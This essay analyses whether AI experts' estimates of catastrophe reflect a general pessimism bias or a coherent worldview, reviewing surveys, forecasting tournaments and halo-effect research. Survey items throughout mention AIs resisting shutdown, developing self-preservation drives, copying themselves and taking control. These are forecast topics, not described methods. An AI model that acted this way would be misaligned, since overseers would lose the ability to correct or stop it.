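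The climate survey only weakly supports this idea. Someone who doesn't trust governments to cut emissions may not trust them to manage how much sunlight reaches the Earth either, so the combination that puzzled Heninger isn't necessarily a bias. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger also found that people who expected severe damage in their own country were more supportive of geoengineering. If pessimism alone made people reject it, these people should have been less supportive.

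Heninger proposed a better test, which was to ask people questions about climate change that have no obvious connection to each other. One was how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming, and another was how much carbon dioxide the United States would emit in 2040. An expert has little reason to base an estimate about the monsoon on an opinion about American emissions. If people who answered one such question pessimistically also tended to answer the others pessimistically, a general factor would be a natural explanation.

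For AI, Heninger listed nine questions. Two concern speed: how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive and how abruptly AI will improve afterwards. Three concern values and control: whether small errors in an AI's values would matter much, how hard it is to teach an AI any values, and how hard it is to build one that lets people correct it. Another is whether minor failures will come before catastrophic ones. Two more are how hard it would be to design good rules for AI research and how hard it would be to enforce them. The last is how likely human extinction is if nobody solves the problem of aligning AI with human values.

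Heninger expected some of these answers to be related, but thought it would be surprising if they all were. People disagree about which answers should go together. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, seems to think that an early arrival makes an abrupt takeoff less likely, so these two gloomy-sounding answers would tend not to occur together. Heninger had the vague impression that many people's answers did correlate, but admitted he had no good evidence for this.

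If experts answered each of the nine questions independently, few would be gloomy about nearly all of them. Suppose each question has one gloomy and one hopeful answer, both equally likely. There are then 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Two are entirely gloomy or entirely hopeful, and another 18 have a single exception, so fewer than 4% of people would give eight or nine answers of the same kind. Heninger suggested picking one of the 512 combinations at random and trying to write a plausible future that fits it, to see whether the mixed combinations make sense.

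The prediction is about correlations among the nine answers, because each answer would correlate with p(doom) even in a perfectly careful group. Suppose people's nine answers are unrelated and vary equally, and each person's overall pessimism is the sum of their answers. Each answer then has a correlation of 1/√9, or 0.33, with the total. Pessimists would give gloomier answers than optimists about every cause, on average, even though nobody had started from a general feeling. Researchers who only compared the two groups' ratings could easily mistake this difference for a halo effect.

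Heninger described the general factor as related to the halo effect but less emotional, because people who expect the worst often have detailed arguments for it. Heninger was suspicious because many different futures are plausible, yet the ones people describe in detail seem to be gloomy or hopeful in nearly every respect.

### What Heninger's checks could have found

Heninger informally compared answers to three pairs of questions in the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, an earlier round of the 2023 survey.

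| First question | Second question |
|---|---|
| How likely is technological progress to be ten times faster two years after human-level AI? | In what year does human-level AI become 50% likely? |
| How likely is AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI? | How likely is human-level AI within 20 years? |
| How likely is human extinction because people lose control of such AI? | How likely is human-level AI within ten years? |

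None of the pairs looked correlated. Heninger was unsure whether the researchers had several detailed models of the future or not even a simple one. He thought the survey was probably the wrong place to look for such models, since few respondents specialised in AI safety.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Every pair includes the date when human-level AI arrives, and a machine learning researcher may well regard an early date as good news. An optimist and a pessimist could both give early dates for opposite reasons, which would hide a general factor. No pair compares two causes of failure, such as weak rules and the difficulty of controlling AI.

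The sample may also have been too small for a correlation to be visible. AI Impacts sent most questions in the 2023 survey to a random 5–50% of respondents, and describes its other surveys as very similar. If two questions each went to a random half of the 738 people who took part in 2022, about 185 would have answered both. The standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 1/√185, or 0.07. A true correlation of 0.15 would be only just detectable with a statistical test, and hard to see by looking at the answers.

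Heninger also mentioned a graph that Rob Bensinger posted on Twitter, but gave it little weight. The graph came with a warning that it was out of date and full of "huge outrageous errors". In it, people's answers to two questions about AI doom seemed to be correlated and to fall into two groups. Taken at face value, this could mean that most people's p(doom) is close to zero or one.

Many AI researchers evidently had mixed expectations. Grace and colleagues found that 48% of researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Safety specialists might be more divided than AI researchers in general.

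### Two sets of beliefs among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about the size of the danger and some of the reasons for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. One statement was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Others were about possible causes, such as whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, or whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

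Field found that the answers formed two sets of related beliefs. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could simply switch them off. Field called this the "controllable tool" view. People who thought that drives for self-preservation would emerge in AIs also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field called this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

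Heninger's hypothesis predicts these links between an expected outcome and its supposed causes, but any coherent argument would also produce them. If people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, the danger is smaller. Nobody should expect answers to these questions to be independent in the way that answers about the monsoon and American emissions might be.

The results also don't show that experts belong to two separate camps. Field's network diagram connects statements rather than people, and the two sets of beliefs could be opposite ends of one scale, with most experts somewhere in the middle. Answers to the statement that risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. It would have been 2 if experts had split evenly between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and 1.41 if they had spread evenly over all five answers. But two milder camps, one at 2 and the other at 4 on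 the five-point scale, could produce a figure close to Field's.

Some experts also gave answers that together do not fit a single attitude toward AI. In Field's results, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both, because the figures add up to 120%. The two beliefs are compatible, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention, but a person answering from a general feeling about AI would probably have agreed with only one.

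Field's averages by profession provide another check. Safety researchers were much less likely than academics to think the risks overstated. If a general outlook explained all their answers, the two groups should differ by a similar amount on the mechanisms. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two groups divided by the standard deviation among all respondents, so that the rows are comparable.

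| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.4 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.2 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.0 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
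| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.3 |

The groups disagreed strongly about whether people could switch AIs off, but only slightly about whether AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves. This suggests the safety researchers were not simply giving the gloomier answer to every question. However, only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, because their averages are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). If so, each gap between the groups has a standard error of about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the survey, and they may have learned similar arguments there.

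Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence. Those who said "soon" rated the statement that people can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who said "never". As in the climate puzzle, a preference about policy goes with a belief about a mechanism, but here the direction makes sense, because someone who believes people can always turn AIs off has less reason to delay.

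The survey included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three warned about technological risks, including two about AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't discuss existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. If a passage had made people expect a worse outcome, Field could have seen whether their beliefs about unrelated mechanisms changed too, somewhat as Staw did by telling students how their groups had performed. But concern rose only slightly after the reading, and Field could not show that the passages had any effect.

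Field took the small changes as a sign that experts have robust worldviews. They may equally have resulted from short passages and a small sample, since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Some passages also argued for particular causes of danger, so any change in beliefs about causes might have come directly from those arguments.

### Does thinking about AI risk make people more pessimistic?

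Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Participants reported how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew this term better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² = 0.053).

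The difference was larger for familiarity with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Among participants who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of participants knew it that well, or about 25 people if everyone answered, so the 15% is around four people.

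Reading about instrumental convergence may convince people that AI is dangerous, as Field suggests, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Or people may pick up both the vocabulary and the pessimism from the same colleagues. Field surveyed participants only once, so the correlation between familiarity and concern could have any of these explanations.

The 2023 survey has the same problem on a larger scale. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with options ranging from "very little" (for example, someone who could not remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (someone with a particular interest in it). Researchers who had thought more about the subject tended to expect worse outcomes. This should make the public more worried if careful thought reveals real dangers,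 but not if worried people merely spend more time on the subject.

Worried people may also be more willing to take part in such a survey. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers probably responded more often than others, but that they were too few to affect the results much, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". Respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median for extinction-like outcomes as the whole sample.

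That identical median is compatible with the link between thought and pessimism, because a median can stay the same while many answers change. AI Impacts calculates that the 45th and 47.5th percentiles are also 5%, which suggests that many people gave exactly that answer. If 40 of 100 researchers say 1%, 30 say 5% and 30 say 20%, the median is 5% and the mean is 7.9%. If ten of those who said 20% had said 50% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would be 10.9%. The AI Impacts figures are good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the 5% median, but they do not rule out a substantial difference elsewhere in the range.

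Neither survey compared how researchers who had thought more or less about AI rated separate causes. Pessimists who have thought a lot about AI might have more specific views than other people, and rate two or three causes high and the rest low. Or, after years of preparing for a catastrophe, they might think nearly every cause could contribute to it, and rate most of them high.

### Pessimism about other catastrophes

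Heninger also wondered whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others. This would be a useful test, because beliefs about controlling AI have little bearing on, say, an asteroid impact. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used forecasts from the 2022 existential risk tournament to study whether faster science would make the world safer or more dangerous. It considered biological dangers but excluded those from AI, so it cannot show whether pessimism about AI goes with pessimism about other catastrophes.

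Clancy's figures do allow a narrower comparison between two kinds of pandemic. Participants forecast the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, with separate forecasts for genetically engineered pathogens and for all others. They revised their forecasts after long discussions within and between groups. The table gives the final medians.

| Pathogen | By | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
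|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% | 4.9 |
| Engineered | 2050 | 1.5% | 8% | 5.3 |
| Engineered | 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Not engineered | 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Not engineered | 2050 | 1.69% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Not engineered | 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |

For pathogens that are not genetically engineered, the experts' medians were still two to three times as high as the other group's, so an expectation that terrorists will misuse genetic engineering does not fully explain why the experts were more worried. A general factor could explain the gap, but so could a belief that governments will respond badly to any pandemic. The two kinds of pandemic are also much more closely related than AI and asteroids. The table compares groups, so it cannot show whether the individuals who worried most about engineered pathogens also worried most about natural ones.

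People may also use small probabilities differently. One forecaster may write 1% for anything that seems very unlikely, while another writes 0.01%. The first will look more pessimistic about every catastrophe, even if both feel equally safe. Clancy's estimates fit this explanation fairly well, because the experts and superforecasters differ more on extinction, the less likely outcome. The experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of death from these dangers about 20 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do, but an annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high.

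The same thing can happen with importance ratings. On a five-point scale, one respondent may give most causes a 4 or 5, while another with the same opinions gives mostly 2s and 3s. Ratings of different causes would then be correlated across respondents, much as they would with a halo effect. But how people use the scale should be unrelated to their p(doom), unless those who give high ratings also tend to give high probabilities.

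### Asking experts to assume that a catastrophe has happened

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other scenarios" option. They sent the survey to 135 people and received 75 responses. Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse.

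The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for the others. But respondents disagreed a great deal. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. The average distance from the mean answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if the researchers had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

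These results show that people who work on AI risk can have quite different views about its causes, which counts against the idea that they all endorse every doom scenario equally. The results cannot show whether pessimists exaggerate causes in general, because each researcher's answers had to add up to 100%, so giving more to misuse meant giving less to something else.

This constraint would hide even a strong halo effect. Suppose the answers for all six options vary equally, with variance v, and that the average correlation between them is r. The total is always 100%, so its variance is zero. It is also the sum of six variances and 30 covariances, which gives

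6v + 30rv = 0, and therefore r = −1/5.

Ratings of this kind must have a negative average correlation, whereas a general impression would make separate importance ratings correlate positively.

The design could still show whether pessimists and optimists blame different causes, if respondents also gave an overall p(doom). The published summary doesn't include this comparison, and a difference would be hard to interpret. Suppose two researchers agree that war and misuse together add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but one thinks misaligned AI adds another 18 points and the other thinks it adds two. Ignoring any overlap, their overall estimates are 20% and 4%, and misaligned AI accounts for 90% of the first and 50% of the second. Their disagreement about misaligned AI explains both the pessimist's higher overall estimate and the larger share the pessimist assigns to that cause.

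The sample would make the comparison even harder, because everyone in it worked on AI safety or governance and probably few were real optimists. The definition of catastrophe also included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Pessimists may have been thinking of everyone dying, while people who thought extinction very unlikely had one of these other futures in mind.

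Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked whether respondents had changed their minds about the scenario named after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate of its probability. They may have found the scenario less convincing the longer they worked on AI risk or, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out, they may have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

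## Are linked answers a bias or a consistent view of the world?

Experts who give gloomy answers to many questions about AI may hold a single belief that bears on all of them. For example, a researcher who thinks complex systems are hard to steer has reason to expect trouble with teaching an AI any values, building one that accepts correction, and enforcing rules on the companies that make it. These answers will all be gloomy even if the researcher considers each question carefully and works out a p(doom) only at the end, as Heninger recommends.

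Readers raised this objection in the comments under Heninger's essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that p(doom) ought to be strongly correlated with when artificial general intelligence arrives and how abruptly AI improves afterwards (the speed of "takeoff"), and that those two ought to be strongly correlated with each other. If AI arrives soon and improves abruptly, people have less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. Kokotajlo was surprised that people's views on these questions were not more closely linked.

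One argument suggests the opposite link, that slow takeoffs go with short timelines. In a slow takeoff, useful AI systems appear earlier and speed up research, so general intelligence arrives sooner than it otherwise would. Heninger attributed this link to Christiano. Kokotajlo accepted that the effect exists but thought the difficulty of building general intelligence outweighs it, and recalled that Christiano thought so too. On this view, if general intelligence is hard to build, it will arrive late and companies will approach it gradually, and if it is easy, it will arrive early and suddenly.

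A small model shows how both effects can be real. Let d be how hard general intelligence is to build, and let the gradualness of takeoff be g = d + e, where e is everything else that affects it. Difficulty delays the arrival date, while each unit of gradualness brings it forward by b, so the date is t = d − bg. If d and e are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between date and gradualness is

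1 − 2b.

If b is 0.2, the covariance is 0.6 and gradual takeoffs go with late dates, as Kokotajlo expects. If b is 0.6, the covariance is −0.2 and gradual takeoffs go with early dates, because the faster research outweighs the difficulty. Sound reasoning could produce a correlation in either direction, so neither would be a sign of bias.

Another reader looked for one belief that could explain most of the gloomy answers. The best candidate was the belief that current research leads to general intelligence by default and with little warning. This would explain pessimism about dates, takeoff, alignment and the chance of coordinating in time. But the reader did not see why it would also make people think that institutions can't coordinate at all, or that only a superintelligence can change the world's course much. A belief that AIs, institutions and civilisations are all hard to align would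 explain some of this, but the reader still found the overall case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo largely agreed, and suggested measuring these weaker links to find out how much bias there is.

One pessimistic reader who answered all nine of Heninger's questions expected an early arrival and an abrupt takeoff, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. The same reader thought that teaching an AI values would not be hard, that designing good rules would be relatively easy, and that minor failures would come before catastrophic ones. But the reader gave a reason why each of these would not help much: the danger did not lie in the AI's values, the rules would be hard to enforce, and people would not learn enough from the minor failures. These answers could reflect either a consistent model of the world or a defence of a conclusion the reader had already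 reached.

Preferences about remedies could also link answers. Another reader suggested that climate experts who favour cutting emissions see geoengineering as a competing remedy, and so oppose it more strongly the worse they expect climate change to be. Similarly, people who hope technical research will make AI safe might be too pessimistic about regulation.

### Why correlations cannot decide

Imagine a survey in which each of the nine answers comes partly from something they all share and partly from something specific to that question:

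answer = 0.6 × common factor + 0.8 × specific part.

Suppose the common factor and the nine specific parts are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Each answer then also has a variance of 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Any two answers share only the common factor, so each of the 36 pairs has a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

An analyst would usually summarise such a table by finding the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variance, known as the first principal component. Here it gives every answer equal weight, and its variance is

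1 + 8 × 0.36 = 3.88.

The nine answers have a total variance of 9, so this first factor accounts for 3.88 / 9, or about 43%. The other eight components account for about 7% each. Heninger's general factor of doom would produce this pattern of one large component and eight small ones.

However, the calculation cannot identify the common factor. It could be a feeling of doom that respondents consult before every answer, which would be a halo effect. It could equally be a belief that complex systems are hard to steer, from which each answer partly follows. Both would produce the same 36 correlations and the same 43%, and surveying more people would only make those figures more precise.

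Adding p(doom) to the survey barely helps. If p(doom) is the common factor, its correlation with each answer is 0.60. If respondents calculate p(doom) by averaging their nine answers, the correlation is √(3.88 / 9), or 0.66. With 100 respondents, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could easily produce the difference. A much larger survey could detect it, but the result would be informative only if people averaged their answers in this simple way.

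### True and illusory halo

Psychologists who study ratings of job performance have faced this problem for decades. They call the real correlation between two qualities true halo. If conscientious workers really are more punctual, for example, ratings of conscientiousness and punctuality should correlate. Illusory halo, or halo error, is the extra correlation that comes from a rater's general impression of the worker.

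Researchers can tell a bias from a consistent view of the world when they know how strongly the rated qualities are actually correlated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people watched and rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and the effect was reliable only when the differences were extreme. People overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. This supports Heninger's idea of asking about things with no obvious connection, such as the monsoon and American emissions, because a halo effect should be easiest to see there.

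Respondents can have a good reason to link two answers and still be biased. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the size of the real correlations and the size of the raters' error. If the same is true of AI experts, Kokotajlo could be right that their answers should be correlated, but a general impression could still have made the correlations too strong.

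*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) reviews the research and rejects most of the traditional view, including the assumptions that halo error is common and that it inflates correlations. Because studies had often failed to separate true from illusory halo, the review proposes a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research. A survey that turned the average correlation between experts' answers into a "doom bias" score would likewise fail to separate bias from a consistent view of the world.

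A further difficulty with AI risk is that all the experts are judging the same future, so nobody can count how often an early arrival comes with an abrupt takeoff. Thorndike's officers rated many men, and a researcher could in principle have measured whether intelligence and physique really went together among them. For AI risk, the nearest thing to true halo is how much a careful person should change one answer after learning the other, and experts disagree about that.

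### Evidence that would separate them

Correlations between experts' answers look the same whether they come from a bias or from a consistent view of the world. To tell which, researchers would need to see how the answers respond when something changes, or ask about subjects to which the shared belief does not apply.

| Evidence | If a general impression drives the answers | If a shared belief about causes drives them |
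|---|---|---|
| Experts receive good or bad news about the overall outcome, at random | Ratings of most causes change | Ratings change only as far as the news implies something about those causes |
| Experts answer questions with no logical link | Answers still correlate | Answers do not correlate |
| Experts see evidence about one specific cause | Nothing changes, or nearly everything does | The rating of that cause changes, and p(doom) changes somewhat |

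As in Staw's experiment, random assignment would ensure that any difference between the groups' ratings came from the news. But an expert who hears that respected forecasters have become more pessimistic may reasonably infer that the forecasters have learned something about causes. The news would therefore have to give as little reason as possible for that inference.

Logically unrelated questions about AI risk are hard to find. Someone who thinks governments are incompetent has a reason to be pessimistic about regulation, international agreements and the response to early accidents. Questions from outside AI are less likely to be linked in this way, but answers could still correlate because some people tend to give high numbers.

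Sufficiently specific evidence about one cause can show the direction of an expert's reasoning. In the nine-answer example, if an expert learns that a new method reliably makes one type of AI accept correction, this should change only the specific part of the answer about correction and not affect the other eight answers. If the expert instead concludes that complex systems in general are easier to steer, the common factor has changed, so all nine answers should become more optimistic, which researchers could mistake for a halo effect.

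The closest evidence on AI experts comes from two projects in which the Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters with opposing views exchange arguments for weeks or months.

### Two attempts to bring forecasters together

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave specialists and superforecasters an incentive to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the discussion barely changed either side's views. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every other extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear and biological ones, but the gap was much larger for AI. General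 pessimism might explain why experts gave higher estimates for every risk, but it wouldn't explain why the gap was so much larger for AI.

Some critics thought the participants had not engaged enough with each other, or had never heard the best case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

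The 22 participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The table gives each group's medians.

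| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
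| Severe harm from AI at any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small convergence had little to do with persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap either, because in a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself.

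The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. If they did not, it would shrink to about 19.2. Combining the pair's own estimates gives a 22% chance of such a finding, so the expected gap is

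0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points,

which is about 5% smaller than before. The gap shrinks mainly because the concerned participant would relax if nothing happened.

Such a small effect could occur even if people were open-minded, because arithmetic limits how much they could expect to change their minds. A consistent forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Other things could also happen in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100.

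The groups' estimates were much closer over the next thousand years. "Severe harm" in the table covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10. Sceptics thought such outcomes fairly likely but spread them over centuries, while concerned participants expected nearly all the danger before 2100. The figures for each period do not add up to the total because they are medians. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas, and both groups expected it this century. Sceptics thought that the remaining tasks, slow progress in robotics and the time needed to adopt new technology would delay any loss of human control. Three of the 11 sceptics did not think AI would ever replace humans as the main force.

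### Different models or biased reading?

If general pessimism drove the concerned group's answers, it should have raised their estimates for every kind of harm, but the medians for separate outcomes by 2100 don't seem to fit that pattern.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned as a multiple of sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
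| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |

The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about misuse that damages well-being without killing everyone. The survey treated these outcomes as mutually exclusive, so people who gave extinction about 15% had less probability left for other outcomes. But that would lower a 4% estimate only to about 3.4%. Although the groups were small, the pattern suggests that they disagreed mainly about AIs acting on their own.

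Forecasts about economic growth are also hard to explain by a single mood. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. The lowest forecast among the concerned participants was above the highest among the sceptics. But both groups were divided over what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Five concerned participants thought it would be a bad sign and six a good one. Among the sceptics, five thought it would be a bad sign, two a good one, and four thought it made no difference. Some participants reasoned that the economy could grow so fast only if AIs were under control, and others that AIs powerful enough to cause such growth would be dangerous.

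The concerned group's forecasts also depended heavily on whether the alignment problem is solved. If researchers found a solution that most careful experts accepted in principle, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic thought such a solution equally likely, but their forecast would not change. This is consistent with the concerned participants having based their p(doom) largely on the difficulty of alignment. Someone with a fixed sense of doom would be more likely to turn to another risk and keep their forecast high.

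But these were predictions about how people would change their minds, and they could be wrong. Concerned participants often expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy news. Their conditional forecasts could also be unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, they treated two increasingly deadly AI incidents before 2030 as one of the worst possible signs. After about an hour, the median participant treated the incidents as a good sign and gave a 17% chance of catastrophe if they happened, compared with the group's original median of 25%.

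Sceptics and concerned participants also put the same kinds of steps together differently. Sceptics tended to think that a long series of things must go wrong before humanity dies out, and concerned participants that a long series of things must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent steps, and everyone agrees that each has a 30% chance of going wrong. If catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, its probability is

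0.3⁵ = 0.24%.

If any one of them is enough, it is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

People can therefore agree about every separate cause and still have very different p(doom) values. If "important" means the share of risk that a cause accounts for, the sceptic should even rate each cause higher than the pessimist does. Making one step completely safe would remove all the risk in the sceptic's view, but would lower it only from 83% to 76% in the pessimist's.

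But a consistent view of the world can still affect how people read new evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two invented studies with opposite findings on whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better, whichever research method it used, and said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

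It can be reasonable to trust an unwelcome study less. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder, and thinks a typical study has a 70% chance of being sound. Sound studies reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. After a study that agrees with the reader, the chance that it is sound should rise to

(0.7 × 0.82) / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 79%,

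where 0.82 is the chance that a sound study would agree. After a study that disagrees, it should fall to 46%. But the two results should still cancel out and leave the reader exactly 90% sure. Becoming more certain after reading both is much harder to defend than trusting one more than the other.

The participants in the adversarial collaboration did not become more extreme in this way. The two medians moved slightly closer together, but this is weak evidence that the participants read each other's arguments fairly, given the news about AI policy.

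Participants' expectations may also have affected their forecasts by shaping how they interpreted the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned participant might imagine an AI defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless incident that only technically counts. They would then give different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same real event. This resembles a halo effect, because participants use the outcome they expect to fill in details that the question leaves out. Those details could also be a sensible guess about which kind of incident is more likely.

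The two groups also paid attention to different people. If several well-known alignment researchers had halved their own estimates, the concerned participants' median forecast would have fallen from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only because of good new evidence. That assumption is reasonable, but it means a group has little chance of finding out if its trusted experts are biased.

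Lasting disagreement does not prove that anyone is irrational. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current beliefs are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice. It was clearly untrue here, since many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while many concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others.

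Opponents in other debates often fail to agree too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with their opponents had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it had not and 41% said it was complicated.

The 2023 project therefore gives fairly good evidence that the two groups had different models of how AI would develop, and weaker evidence that expectations affected how they interpreted events. Both are probably true, but the project could not measure how much each contributed because the participants had chosen their views long before it began.

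### Selection, incentives and missing feedback

People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to work on AI safety. Safety researchers could therefore be unusually pessimistic even if they have learned nothing about the danger from their work. But people who think AI is safe are also more willing to make a career of building it, so developers' survey answers may be too optimistic for the same reason.

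Funders can strengthen this selection. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the foundation, concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He may have been right, but he could not learn from worried people how many well-informed people were not worried. Open Philanthropy later paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. The Forecasting Research Institute selected the sceptics just as carefully, inviting people who had already given low forecasts.

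Choosing people with extreme views also makes their answers look more closely linked. In the nine-answer example, suppose a researcher surveys only people whose common factor is two standard deviations above or below average, in equal numbers. The variance of each answer rises to 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 = 2.08, and the covariance between any two answers rises to 0.36 × 4 = 1.44. The correlation is then 1.44 / 2.08 = 0.69 instead of 0.36, although nobody has changed how they think. Public debates between well-known optimists and pessimists probably exaggerate the general factor of doom in the same way.

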